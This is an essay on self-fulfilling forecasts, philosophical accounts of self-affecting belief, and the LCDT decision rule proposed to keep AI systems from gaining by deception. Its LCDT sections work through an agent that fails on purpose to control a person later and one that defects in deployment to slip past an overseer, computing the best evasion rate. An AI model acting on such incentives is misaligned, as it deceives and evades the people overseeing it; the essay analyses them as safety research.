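Other proposals change the setup instead of the score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has predictors compete. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider training that adjusts a forecast without rewarding its effect on the outcome.

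### Having no reason to influence, and having a reason not to

Under the corrected loss, all fixed points score the same, so the predictor no longer gains by choosing an extreme one, but it also has no reason to avoid one. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would score equally. Even a slight additional incentive, or the way the predictor breaks ties, could lead it to announce the forecast that ruins the bank.

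A predictor has a reason to avoid influence only if influencing people makes its score worse. Suppose a footballer shoots 90% of his penalties to the left. He dislikes being predictable, so if a website publishes a probability p that his next penalty will go left, he shoots left with probability

f(p) = 1 − p

The expected quadratic loss of a published forecast is then

(1 − p)(1 − 2p) + p²
= 1 − 3p + 3p²

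The expected loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. The best report is honest in this case, because the fixed point happens to be the forecast at which the predictor's loss is the same whatever the outcome. But if nobody saw the forecast until after the match, the footballer would shoot as usual, and the predictor could forecast 90% with an expected loss of only 0.09.

This predictor would give up any amount of reward below 0.16 to have its forecast sealed so that no one hears it, whereas a predictor indifferent to its influence would give up nothing.

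More generally, let q be the probability of the event if nobody reads the forecast. Under the quadratic rule, the predictor prefers a sealed report exactly when

q(1 − q) < the lowest value, over all p, of (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The left side is the predictor's expected loss from an honest sealed report, and the right side is the lowest expected loss it can achieve by announcing a prediction. The same comparison applies to any other strictly proper scoring rule, using that rule's expected losses instead of the quadratic ones.

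The condition certainly holds if every announcement would leave the outcome less predictable than silence would, but it can also hold when some announcements make the outcome more predictable. For example, the website could make the footballer shoot left every time by announcing a 0% chance that he will. But announcements make him perfectly predictable only when the forecast is completely wrong, and that error lowers the website's reward by more than the predictability raises it.

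Whether the petrol predictor gains by publishing its forecast depends on how likely a shortage would be without one. If the chance would be 40%, a sealed report has an expected loss of 0.24, and publishing a forecast of 0% reduces this to 0.20. If the chance would be 20%, a sealed report has an expected loss of only 0.16, so the predictor does better when nobody reads its forecast. The same predictor can therefore benefit from influencing the outcome on some questions but not others.

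Avoiding influence also isn't always good for the people concerned. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives an example in which a forecast above 50% leads to an intervention that reduces the probability of an event from 80% to 25%. Suppose the event is a large wave of Covid-19 infections. No announced forecast can have an expected loss below 0.25, but a sealed forecast of 80% has an expected loss of 0.16. A predictor minimizing its expected loss would therefore keep its forecast sealed, even though publishing it would probably prevent the wave.

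## What should one believe when the belief affects its own truth?

Sealing a forecast stops other people from reacting to it. But a belief can affect the outcome even if nobody announces it, because it changes how the believer behaves or because other people can guess it.

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. In epistemic decision theory, credences take the place of acts and the only payoff is accuracy. The aim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains, is to derive rules for rational belief from rules for rational choice. Joyce and Weatherson's *Accuracy and the Imps* (2019) gives the example of a forecaster who is 40% confident that it will rain next week and 40% confident that it won't. Under the quadratic rule, his average loss is 0.26 whether or not it rains. If he were 50% confident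 of each, it would be 0.25, so he can be certain of improving his accuracy by moving to credences that add up to 1, as the laws of probability require.

This argument assumes that the forecaster's credences don't affect the weather. In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves published five cases in which a person's credences are linked to the facts they are about.

### Promotion, Leap and Arrogance

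In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers employees who lack confidence, and Alice can't pretend to lack it. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Her confidence makes promotion less likely, just as a published forecast makes the footballer who dislikes being predictable less likely to do what it predicts. Her expected loss is 1 − 3x + 3x², the same as for that forecast. It is lowest at 50%, which is also the only credence that matches her chance of promotion.

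In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will make it is x, his chance of making it is also x. Here, every credence matches the chance it produces, so none seems mistaken. But his expected loss is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If he cares only about accuracy, he should become certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fail.

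In Arrogance, a woman wonders whether she is arrogant. People who think they are arrogant tend not to be, so if she ends up with credence x that she is arrogant, this is evidence that the probability is 1 − x. Her opinion is correlated with her arrogance but doesn't affect it.

An evidential rule for belief picks the credence with the lowest expected loss, given that one holds it. This is the same calculation as Alice's, and it gives 50%. A causal rule holds fixed the probability that the woman is arrogant, since her opinion can't change it. If she starts out 80% sure, a credence of 80% looks best. But being 80% sure is evidence that the right credence is 20%, and being 20% sure is evidence that it is 80%. So she can settle only at 50%, like the traveller whom Death is waiting for.

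### Embezzlement

In Greaves's counterpart of Newcomb's problem, an office worker has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled money. The colleague is very good at predicting her opinions, and he had a chance to tamper with some files before she read them. If he predicted that her credence in his guilt would be x, there is a chance of x that he scrambled the files by tossing a coin for each statement and replacing the statement with its opposite if the coin landed heads.

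Say the files contain ten statements. All ten are true if he left the files alone, but each has a 50% chance of being true if he scrambled them. She has read them and must decide how confident to be of his guilt and of each statement. Nothing she believes now can change what he did to the files.

The table shows her total expected quadratic loss over all eleven propositions. The last column assumes that the colleague's predictions are never wrong, so he scrambled the files if she is certain of his guilt and left them alone if she is certain of his innocence.

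| Credence in his guilt | Credence in each statement | Loss if files scrambled | Loss if files intact | Loss conditional on her credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0% | 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0% | 100% | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Under the evidential rule, she should be certain that her colleague is innocent and that all ten statements are true. She would then be wrong about him but right about the statements. With a perfect predictor, the evidential rule favours denying his guilt whenever the files contain more than four statements.

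Under the causal rule, she should compare credences while holding the state of the files fixed. Being certain of his guilt then reduces her loss by 1, whatever she thinks of the ten statements and whether or not he scrambled the files. So she should believe what her evidence shows.

The causal rule doesn't immediately settle what she should think of the statements. If s is her probability that he scrambled the files, the best credence in each statement is 1 − s/2. Suppose s starts at 50%, so the best credence is 75%. When she notices she is certain of his guilt, she can infer that he predicted this and scrambled the files. That raises s to 100% and lowers the best credence to 50%.

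She ends up with a loss of 2.5, while someone who follows the evidential rule has a loss of only 1. This is the "why ain'cha rich?" objection again, with accuracy in place of money. She can reply, as a two-boxer would, that the files were already scrambled when she formed her opinion, and that denying the colleague's guilt would only have added another mistake.

### Imps

The causal rule gives the intuitive answer in Embezzlement, but not in Greaves's remaining case. In that case, Emily sees a child playing in front of her in a garden. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2.

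If Emily believes her eyes, each child has a 50% chance of coming out. The best she can do is to have a credence of 50% for each, and her expected loss is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child on the grass, all ten will certainly come out, and she can be certain of that too. She is then completely wrong about one child and completely right about ten, for a loss of 1. For credences in between, her expected loss is

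(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2)
= 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

This is lowest at x = 0. Under both the causal and evidential rules, Emily should deny that the child is there, because her belief causes the children to come out.

Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. Some philosophers think such bribes can be worth taking, but many find it irrational to deny what is in plain view. If someone offered Emily a million dollars to believe that the grass was empty, she would have a practical reason to believe it but no evidence for it. The imps offer her accuracy instead of money, but their offer isn't evidence about the grass either.

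Greaves concluded that one version of the causal rule handles most of the cases well, but that no rule she considered gives the intuitive answer in Imps. The failure in Imps also casts doubt on the causal rule's success in Embezzlement. The office worker in Embezzlement and Emily in Imps both have conclusive evidence for the belief they would have to give up, so it seems odd that the office worker should keep her belief only because the colleague tampered with the files too early for the belief to affect them.

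### Does the bribe make Emily more accurate?

Joyce and Weatherson reply that Greaves counts too few beliefs. Someone with credences about eleven children is also committed to credences about every combination of them. If Emily takes the bribe, she must be certain that the child on the grass and the first summerhouse child are not both outside, although they are. Taking the bribe also makes some combined beliefs more accurate. Her confidence that the first two summerhouse children will both come out rises from 25% to 100%, and they do both come out.

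Eleven children can each be outside or not, which gives 2,048 possibilities. Joyce and Weatherson score Emily on every proposition she can form by grouping these possibilities. Her average loss is then about 0.25 if she refuses the bribe and 0.5 if she takes it. Taking it makes half of her beliefs completely wrong, which is as inaccurate as anyone with coherent credences can be.

Combinations are worth scoring even when no imps are involved. Suppose one forecaster gives a 75% chance of a storm on Wednesday and a 25% chance of one on Thursday instead. Another gives no chance of a storm all week. If the storm comes on Thursday, the first forecaster's total loss over the daily forecasts is 1.125 and the second's is 1, even though only the first knew that a storm was coming.

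But Joyce and Weatherson's result covers only bribes that require certainty in something false, and they expect that smaller bribes will often still be worth taking. Greaves's own formula allows a smaller one. If Emily lowers her credence in the child on the grass to 40%, each of the other children has an 80% chance of coming out. Her average loss over all combinations is then about 0.2485, slightly below the 0.2498 she gets by believing what she sees. A more generous bribe would make the gain much larger. If lowering her credence to 50% were enough to make all ten children certain to come out, her average loss would fall to 0.125. So counting every belief makes the most extreme form of Greaves's bribe unattractive, but it doesn't explain why taking bribes is irrational.

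Selim Berker, who published similar cases in 2013, gives a more direct explanation. He thinks a belief's justification doesn't depend on whether it leads to true beliefs about other things. Joyce and Weatherson reject this principle. When the rain forecaster goes from 40% and 40% to 50% and 50%, one of his credences becomes less accurate, so the change is an improvement only if he may count the two together. Berker's principle also doesn't help with Leap, where Bob can improve the accuracy of the belief he is forming.

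### Beliefs that undermine themselves

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that people should sometimes accept such advice, even if it means breaking the laws of probability. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* illustrates his argument with a yoga student. Her reliable teacher tells her that she will manage a handstand if and only if her credence that she will is at most 50%.

If she is 50% confident of success and 50% confident of failure, she succeeds and her loss is 0.5. If she is certain of success, she fails and her loss is 2. But if she is 50% confident of success and 0% confident of failure, she succeeds and her loss is only 0.25. No other pair of credences gives a lower loss, so on Caie's view she should have credences that add up to 50%.

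Such credences can cost her money. If she bets by them, she will sell a ticket that pays $1 if she succeeds for 50 cents, and will give away a ticket that pays $1 if she fails. She then has to pay out $1 whether or not the handstand succeeds, so she is certain to lose 50 cents. Caie could reply that this is only a practical problem. However, to keep her accuracy she also has to remain only 50% confident that she will succeed, even though she can work out from her own credence that she will.

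Coherent credences have a similar problem. Whichever ones she holds, she can infer whether she will succeed, which gives her reason to change them. Carr thinks neither option is attractive, so the case doesn't settle much. Carr relies instead on an example about a handstand, which has the same structure as Leap: the student's credence that she will succeed becomes her chance of success.

Suppose that, on learning how her confidence affects her chances, the student would be 50% confident of success. Under standard Bayesian updating, she should adopt that credence, but to be as accurate as possible she must be certain of either success or failure. Carr argues that the evidence allows 50% confidence. The student may have good reason to think that she tends to be unsure in situations like this. The teacher's statement also doesn't favour success over failure, and it would be strange for the same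 evidence to support certainty in either one but nothing in between.

### What is accuracy for?

James Joyce proposed a test of stability in 2009, before Greaves's paper. On this test, a rational person can't hold credences if they would lead her to estimate that other credences are more accurate. In Promotion, only a credence of 50% passes. If Alice is 80% confident, she knows that her chance of promotion is 20%, so a credence of 20% would be more accurate. In Leap, every credence passes.

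As Carr reports, Joyce replied to Caie's example by distinguishing the act of adopting a credence from the resulting credence. Causal decision theorists would advise someone to take a pill now that makes her take one box in Newcomb's problem later, but would still call the later choice irrational. Similarly, the yoga student might be right to adopt incoherent credences but be irrational once she has them.

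Carr objects that this doesn't work for self-fulfilling beliefs. If the student becomes certain that she will do the handstand, the resulting credence is coherent, accurate and stable. The only thing wrong with it is how she formed it, because her evidence didn't support the change. Joyce would then have to both recommend and criticise the change.

Carr also argues that the usual formula for expected accuracy doesn't measure how accurate a person would be if she held a given credence. The formula assesses a credence partly by situations in which she doesn't hold it. Suppose the student is 50% confident that she'll succeed. The formula uses her present probabilities to assess every credence, so certainty of success has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and her present credence has one of 0.25. But she knows that if she became certain of success, she would succeed and her loss would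 be zero.

According to Carr, philosophers must therefore either assess credences by how accurate people would be if they held them, and accept bribes and incoherence, or keep the usual formula and give up the idea that rational people pursue accuracy. Carr prefers the second option, but admits that it doesn't explain why the formula matters. This option even permits someone to be certain of a claim and also certain that she doesn't believe it.

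Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, similarly argue that epistemic decision theory conflates two projects. They criticise propriety, the principle that anyone with coherent credences should expect those credences to be at least as accurate as any others. In the yoga student's case, the principle holds if she assesses other credences against the world as she now takes it to be, but fails if she takes into account the effects of adopting them.

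### Fitting the world

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend the usual formula by appealing to what philosophers call direction of fit. Actions are good if they make the world match what we want, whereas beliefs are good if they match the world. Konek and Levinstein borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. But if the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record.

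Konek and Levinstein therefore use causal decision theory to evaluate the act of adopting a credence, and the usual formula to evaluate the credence itself. If Emily cares only about accuracy, her best act is to adopt the false belief. But she would be irrational to hold it, because other credences fit the world better. With those credences, she would believe both that a child is on the grass and that all ten others will come out. She can't adopt them without changing what the ten children do, but Konek and Levinstein think this doesn't matter when judging whether her present belief is rational.

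They point out that many acts, such as reading a sister's diary, can make people's beliefs more accurate. Leaving the diary alone doesn't make someone's beliefs irrational. For the same reason, Emily isn't irrational if she passes up a chance to make the summerhouse children more predictable.

Their test gives the following results for the five cases. They don't analyse Arrogance or Embezzlement, but the test works the same way there.

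| Case | Link | Best act, causal rule | Best act, evidential rule | Credences that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Causal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leap | Causal | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% | Any |
| Arrogance | Correlation | Depends on her starting view; stable at 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Imps (child on the grass) | Causal | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Embezzlement (guilt) | Correlation | 100% | 0% | 100% |

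Unlike the causal rule, the test treats Emily and the office worker alike.

Konek and Levinstein answer Carr by comparing two ways of choosing a birthday present. You could find out what your partner wants and buy it, or you could buy socks and give your partner a pill that makes them want socks. The pill may produce a better match, but it isn't a way of choosing good presents. Likewise, they think rules of rational belief help people become accurate in the right way, by fitting their beliefs to the world. This is a reasonable account of what people want from beliefs, but it concedes part of Carr's point, since it implies that people shouldn't pursue accuracy by every available means.

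Konek and Levinstein's test also depends on evidence more than it may seem to. Once Emily is certain there is no child on the grass, her own credences imply that she is perfectly accurate. To call her irrational, they require her to estimate her accuracy from the chances her evidence establishes, even where her credences differ from those chances. They acknowledge that this principle doesn't hold in every case, because a bribe could reward her for having false beliefs about the chances.

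Sometimes no credence passes the test. Suppose Alice's boss will certainly promote her if her credence that she'll be promoted is below 50%, and certainly won't otherwise. Whatever her credence, she can see that a different one would be more accurate. The threshold works in the same way as the one that made every traffic forecast wrong. Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice can't be rational in this case, and blame her situation rather than their theory.

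### Beliefs and announcements

Direction of fit gives people a reason to ignore a belief's effects when they judge whether it is rational, but it doesn't give forecasters a reason to ignore the effects of an announcement, because announcing is an act. The predictor that announces no chance of a petrol shortage may have no false beliefs, since it knows that the chance will be 20%. If it is wrong to make the announcement, that is because the announcement misleads people or because of what it leads them to do.

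A forecaster could still apply the test for beliefs to her announcements. She would take as given the outcome her announcement produces and ask whether a different number would have fitted it better. In the petrol example, only 40% passes. After announcing 0%, for instance, she would prefer to have said 20%, and after announcing 20%, she would prefer 30%. The forecasts that pass are exactly the fixed points, so this test would rule out the false forecasts that score best under the quadratic rule.

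However, it doesn't determine which fixed point she should choose. Forecasts of a 10%, 60% and 90% chance of a bank run all pass, just as every credence passes in Leap. To choose between them, she has to consider how each announcement would affect the depositors.

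## What happens if a predictor assumes that its choices affect no other agents?

A forecaster who considers how each announcement would affect depositors can choose the one that protects them or the one that earns her the best score. One way to remove the temptation to choose for the score is to build a predictor that ignores people's reactions when it chooses a prediction. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes a decision rule for this, lonely causal decision theory (LCDT). An agent that follows it chooses as CDT recommends, but assumes that its choice affects neither other agents' decisions nor its own later ones.

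Shimi and Hubinger mainly wanted a rule under which an AI system would never gain by deceiving people. They found deception too hard to define to forbid directly, so they looked for a broader restriction that would rule it out. An agent that deceives someone is usually trying to change what that person does. If it ignores its effects on other agents' decisions, it has nothing to gain from the deception.

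### Cutting the last link

An agent following LCDT starts with a causal graph in which some nodes are labeled as agents' decisions. Before choosing, it finds every path of arrows from its own decision to another decision and cuts the last arrow on each path. It then picks the act with the best effects in the remaining graph.

For the website that forecasts a petrol shortage, the path is

forecast → drivers' decisions → shortage

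Arrows also run from the forecast and from the shortage to the predictor's score. Under LCDT, the predictor cuts the arrow from the forecast to the drivers' decisions but keeps the one from the forecast to the score, so it still has a reason to give a forecast that matches the outcome.

The predictor still needs a probability for what the drivers will do. To get one, it uses a fixed prior over its own act, which says how likely it is to give each possible forecast. If H is what the drivers decide, then

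P(H) = sum over forecasts a of prior(a) × P(H | do(a))

This is the same whichever forecast the predictor is considering, because the predictor assumes that the drivers react to the forecasts it usually gives, not to the one it is about to give.

CDT also holds some decisions fixed, such as the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but only those the agent can't affect. LCDT holds fixed even the decisions of people whom the agent can affect. It is therefore a proposal for designing AI systems, and nobody defends it as an account of rational choice. It doesn't require the agent to have false beliefs. In the discussion below the post, Hubinger explained that the agent should know that the missing links exist, but should ignore them when it decides.

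Koen Holtman, an AI researcher, restated the rule more exactly in a comment on the post. Holtman used causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with separate kinds of node for decisions, utilities and everything else. In these diagrams, arrows run into each decision from whatever the deciding agent can observe. Many other graphical models of decisions have no arrows into decision nodes, so LCDT would have nothing to cut. Holtman calls the accurate diagram B and the one with links removed C. The agent works out which act would be best in C and then performs it in the real world, which works like B.

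Holtman also compared LCDT with the counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. LCDT breaks the last link in any causal chain leading to a person's decision, while the counterfactual oracle breaks the first. Their answers can differ. A counterfactual oracle predicts a weekend on which drivers see no petrol forecast, while a predictor following LCDT predicts one on which they see a typical forecast.

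### Failing on purpose

Shimi and Hubinger tested their rule on a set of small decision problems. In one, iterated imitation, an agent repeatedly tries to match a person's actions. For example, a clerk puts each letter into one of two trays, and a program gets a point if it picks the same tray. The program can correctly predict the clerk's choice for the first three letters. The fourth letter is worth 10 points. If the program gets the first three wrong, the clerk will copy its choice for the fourth. Otherwise, the clerk will toss a coin.

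| Strategy | First three letters | Fourth letter, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the clerk | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Get the first three wrong on purpose | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Under both CDT and EDT, the program gets the first three letters wrong. The clerk's behaviour is artificial, but AI safety researchers worry about the program's incentive to perform badly at first so that it can control a person later.

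Under LCDT, the program considers how its choice of tray for the first letter affects its point for that letter. It has cut the arrow from that choice to the clerk's fourth decision, and any arrows to its own later decisions. Matching the clerk is then worth one point more than not matching, so it matches. It does the same for the second and third letters. For the fourth, it expects five points from either tray and may pick either. It ends up with 8 points on average, two fewer than it would get by manipulating the clerk.

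Another problem concerns an agent that can't tell whether anyone is watching. In the simplest version, a training round comes before a deployment round, and the agent never knows which one it is in. It can cooperate or defect. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, because an overseer catches it. Defecting in deployment earns 4, because there is no overseer. Cooperating earns nothing and moves the agent on. If it defects with probability d each time, it expects

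d × 1 + (1 − d) × d × 4
= 5d − 4d²

This is highest when d is 5/8, where the agent's expected payoff is about 1.56. (Shimi and Hubinger cite a figure of one-third, which is the usual answer to an older puzzle with different payoffs.) An agent that plans well will therefore cooperate often enough to have a good chance of getting past the overseer.

Under LCDT, the agent assumes that its act can't affect the overseer, so it has no preference between cooperating and defecting in training, but it does better by defecting in deployment. Since it can't tell training from deployment, it always defects, and the overseer catches it in training. Shimi and Hubinger count this as a success because, if they have built an agent that defects, they want to find out while they can still correct it.

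LCDT also removes any reason for the agent to rewrite its own code, because new code would matter only through its later decisions. Suppose an agent earns points for imitating a simulated person. If it could alter the simulation, an agent following CDT would make the person do the same thing every time, which is easier to imitate. An agent following LCDT sees neither benefit nor harm in this, so Shimi and Hubinger have to assume that an indifferent agent will do nothing because that takes the least effort.

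### What the agent can no longer do

The rule also removes harmless kinds of influence. Suppose a household robot can bring its owner tea or coffee, and the owner wants tea. If a machine compares the robot's choice with a written order and awards a point for a match, a robot that follows LCDT brings tea. But if the owner looks at the cup and then decides whether to award the point, the robot cuts the arrow from its choice to the owner's decision. With a prior of 50% on each drink, it expects half a point from either, so it has no preference between them.

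Shimi and Hubinger admit that such an agent can't even ask someone to open a door. Holtman notes a similar result for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. If a person supplies the rewards, every way of behaving looks equally good in the agent's planning diagram. If a sensor supplies them, the agent can still work towards them and loses much of its incentive to manipulate bystanders into helping.

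A less drastic cut doesn't solve this. Shimi and Hubinger considered letting the agent's influence pass through one other decision before cutting the path, but the letter-sorting program then goes back to failing on purpose, because its early choices directly affect the clerk's last one. They also considered cutting the links between all agents, including those between other people. A predictor that did this would be useless for predicting bank runs, because it couldn't foresee that one depositor's withdrawal will prompt another's.

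LCDT's proposers think it is best suited to imitation. If a clerk uses the left tray three times in four and never sees the program's guess, the program should guess left, and there are no causal links from the guess to the clerk for LCDT to cut. They most hope to use it to imitate "HCH", an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of herself, who can consult further copies. An agent that imitated this arrangement well could answer hard questions without wanting anything from the people who asked them.

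Joe Collman, another participant in the discussion, doubted that LCDT could do this efficiently. To imitate people, the agent has to build and adjust a simulation, and parts of that simulation may themselves count as agents. If they do, the agent would misjudge the effects of its own adjustments. Hubinger agreed that the concern was real, and hoped that the agent could simulate people without creating any agents inside the simulation.

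### Are readers the only route into the world?

Forecasting resembles imitation, since a forecaster also tries to match something. Hudson and Treutlein (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, therefore apply LCDT to oracles. They want an oracle to be consequence-blind, meaning it ignores every relation, causal or acausal, between its choice of answer and the world. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as the same whatever it answers, so it can't prefer an answer because of what that answer would bring about.

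Hudson and Treutlein claim that for an oracle, being consequence-blind is equivalent to following LCDT. They argue that CDT already ignores acausal influence, such as the evidence that an oracle's answer provides about a copy's answer. The added assumption that its choices affect no other agents makes the oracle also ignore its influence on those agents, whom they call "necessary intermediaries" between a prediction and its effects. If both claims are right, the oracle has no influence left to exploit.

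But a prediction can affect the world without any person reacting to it. Suppose an oracle publishes a probability p that a stock will rise today, and its only reader is a trading program that buys more shares the higher p is. The purchases push up the price, so the stock rises with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. If the oracle's graph treats the program as ordinary machinery rather than as an agent, there are no links to cut, and LCDT leads to the same choice as CDT. As with a petrol forecast whose outcome follows the same formula, the oracle then scores best under the quadratic rule by announcing that a rise is certain, which raises the probability of a rise to 80%.

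Hudson and Treutlein mention the "flash crash" as an example of self-fulfilling predictions by automated systems. In May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in under an hour, and trading programs did much of the selling. Such programs respond to one another much faster than a person can make a decision.

Whether an oracle is consequence-blind depends on whether its graph still contains a path from its answer to the outcome, not on whether anything on that path has goals. So LCDT makes an oracle consequence-blind only if every such path passes through something that the graph labels as an agent. Labeling the trading program as an agent would save the equivalence, but a spreadsheet that orders stock when a forecast passes some threshold, or a valve that opens when the forecast is rain, would then need the same label.

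### The forecast depends on the prior

Shimi and Hubinger say that it isn't clear how an agent should calculate the prior over its own act, but that the prior makes no difference in their test problems. The prior matters only when a result depends both directly on the agent's choice and on another agent who would react to that choice. This is true of every public forecast whose readers can change the outcome, because the predictor's score depends on both its forecast and that outcome.

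In the petrol example, the chance of a shortage is

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

Suppose the predictor's prior over its own forecast has a mean of 10%. Because f is linear, only the mean matters. The predictor expects drivers to behave as they do after a typical forecast, so it puts the chance of a shortage at 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25%. It treats that chance as unaffected by what it reports, so its best report under any strictly proper scoring rule is 25%. But drivers react to the 25% they see, which makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 32.5%.

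The forecast is too low by 7.5 percentage points. In general, the error is the slope of f multiplied by the gap between the report and the mean of the prior, so here it is 0.5 × 15 points. The predictor is therefore accurate only if people hardly react to its forecasts or if the mean of its prior is close to what it reports.

A predictor that follows CDT would announce 0% here to keep drivers calm, but this one has no incentive to do so. It would give the same forecast even if high forecasts made drivers stay at home, provided that its prior still led to a 25% estimate. This makes it safer, because it no longer searches for the announcement that would push people in a convenient direction. But drivers still read the forecast and change what they do because of it.

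Now suppose that after each weekend, the developers replace the prior with the predictor's latest forecast.

| Weekend | Mean of the prior | Forecast | Actual chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 32.5% | 36.3% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% |
| 4 | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.1% |

The error halves each time, and the forecasts approach the fixed point of 40%. The predictor is only correcting its belief about what it usually forecasts, not aiming for a fixed point, but this has the same effect as repeatedly replacing a forecast with the outcome it would produce.

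When several forecasts would be correct, the starting prior determines which one the predictor reaches. In the bank-run example, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. If the developers start with a prior concentrated on 50%, the predictor announces 47.6%, and its later forecasts drift down to 10%. If they start with one concentrated on 70%, it announces 71.8%, and its later forecasts drift up to 90%. In the second case, the bank is as likely to fail as if the predictor preferred that outcome, although it has no such preference. Whoever chooses the prior therefore strongly influences the depositors, perhaps without realising it.

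Sometimes the forecasts never settle. The footballer who dislikes being predictable shoots left with probability 1 − p after seeing a forecast of p. If the prior is concentrated on 10%, the predictor announces 90%, and he shoots left 10% of the time. It then updates its prior and announces 10%, and he shoots left 90% of the time. The predictor's expected quadratic loss is 0.73 on every penalty, although it could get 0.25 by announcing 50%.

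A predictor that took the shooter's reaction into account would give up some of its reward to have its forecast sealed until after the match. Under LCDT, it would give up nothing, because it assumes that he will shoot the same way whether or not he sees the forecast. LCDT therefore removes a predictor's reasons to avoid influencing people as well as its reasons to influence them.

Hudson and Treutlein accept that this kind of oracle predicts the real world imperfectly. They like that the prior gives it a definite starting point, so it doesn't have to predict its own prediction, but they leave open which prior to use. They also mention replacing the prior with a simpler oracle. Holtman adds that the definition doesn't specify whether the prior may depend on what happened before the decision. The prior could, for example, give more weight to high forecasts when the depots are nearly empty.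 Holtman treats this as a setting designers can adjust to trade usefulness against the risk of manipulation.

A very good prior would bring back the problem of several fixed points. Hudson and Treutlein describe an oracle that has an accurate model of the machine it runs on but doesn't realise it is that machine. To predict the machine's answer, it would have to predict what the machine predicts, and so on. It might end up at a fixed point, though nobody knows which one. They consider such an oracle worrying, but possibly safer than one that picks its fixed point to improve its score.

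### Who counts as an agent?

In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun (2026) still lists LCDT among the possible ways to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, but warns that these proposals have problems of their own. LCDT's most basic problem is that its guarantees all depend on the labels in the causal graph.

A graph could describe a person in such fine detail that no single part of her looks like an agent. LCDT would then allow the system to deceive her, since the system would only be affecting nerve cells. In a graph learned from data, a single node might also stand for a whole room, including the people and the furniture. Someone would have to split that node before LCDT could cut the right links.

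Shimi and Hubinger hope AI systems will learn the concept of an agent without special help. A language model, for instance, has to make sense of many texts about people with beliefs and plans. They also suggest training a system to copy how humans attribute intentions, because humans tend to see agents everywhere and would err on the side of caution. Holtman thinks even imperfect labels would suppress some kinds of manipulation.

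Imperfect labels can also create a new incentive. Suppose that in the petrol example, delivery software also reads the forecast and sends extra tankers to towns where a shortage looks likely. This lowers the chance of a shortage by 0.5p, which exactly cancels the effect of drivers rushing to fill up. The chance is then 20% whatever the website announces, so a predictor that follows CDT will honestly announce 20%.

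A predictor that follows LCDT, with labels on the drivers but none on the software, ignores the drivers' reaction and counts the tankers. With a prior mean of 10%, it puts the chance at 0.25 − 0.5p. Its expected loss, by its own calculation, is

(0.25 − 0.5p)(1 − 2p) + p²
= 0.25 − p + 2p²

This is lowest at p = 25%. So the predictor announces 25%, partly because it expects the tankers to cut the chance to 12.5%. It misreports and tries to steer the outcome because it ignores half of its influence. If it had taken all of its influence into account, it would have reported honestly.

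### The burnt kite

Collman also objected that LCDT can require an agent to plan with a description of the world that makes no sense. For example, an agent might be standing next to a person flying a kite. The agent can remark on the weather or burn the kite. The person can move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily. The agent's prior gives a 10% chance that it will burn the kite.

Now the agent considers burning the kite. Since it can't count any effect on the person's decision, it must still assume a 90% chance that the person has a kite to move. Collman argued that the agent must then suppose either that the fire does nothing or that the person is probably still flying a kite that has almost certainly burnt. Nearly everything an agent does slightly changes someone's later options. If the agent has to treat all such acts as having no effect, it will think it can affect almost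 nothing.

Holtman replied that the calculation would still give an answer. In the planning diagram, the person would go through the motions of flying an invisible kite. Holtman preferred to call this weird rather than incoherent, but agreed that an agent planning with a strange enough diagram might choose useless or dangerous actions. Hubinger accepted the incoherence. The agent would learn about the world using an accurate model and use the altered one only when choosing, so its knowledge wouldn't suffer.

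Collman pointed out that an agent following LCDT would accept any amount of harm caused through other agents in exchange for a tiny gain that doesn't depend on them. It might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its later decisions will be the same either way. Hubinger answered that the agent would also behave this way in training, where the developers would see it and could correct it. This is a good answer to the worry about hidden bad behaviour, but it leaves open Collman's main doubt, which was whether developers could correct the agent often enough to end up with something useful.

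The objection is weaker for forecasts. Collman allowed that an agent can consistently assume that other people won't react to what it does, since this only attributes odd thinking to them. The assumption becomes inconsistent when the act changes what they are able to do. A predictor that publishes 25% while assuming that drivers behave as if they had read 10% is wrong about the drivers, but it doesn't have to believe a contradiction, such as that something both exists and has burnt.

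### Plans that go around people

An LCDT agent can still plan for the distant future, as long as the plan doesn't work by changing agents' decisions. In an example from Shimi and Hubinger, an agent that wants paperclips might start building a factory if, under its prior, its later self would probably continue the work. The program with the letters couldn't gain from such a plan, because its payoff depended on the clerk.

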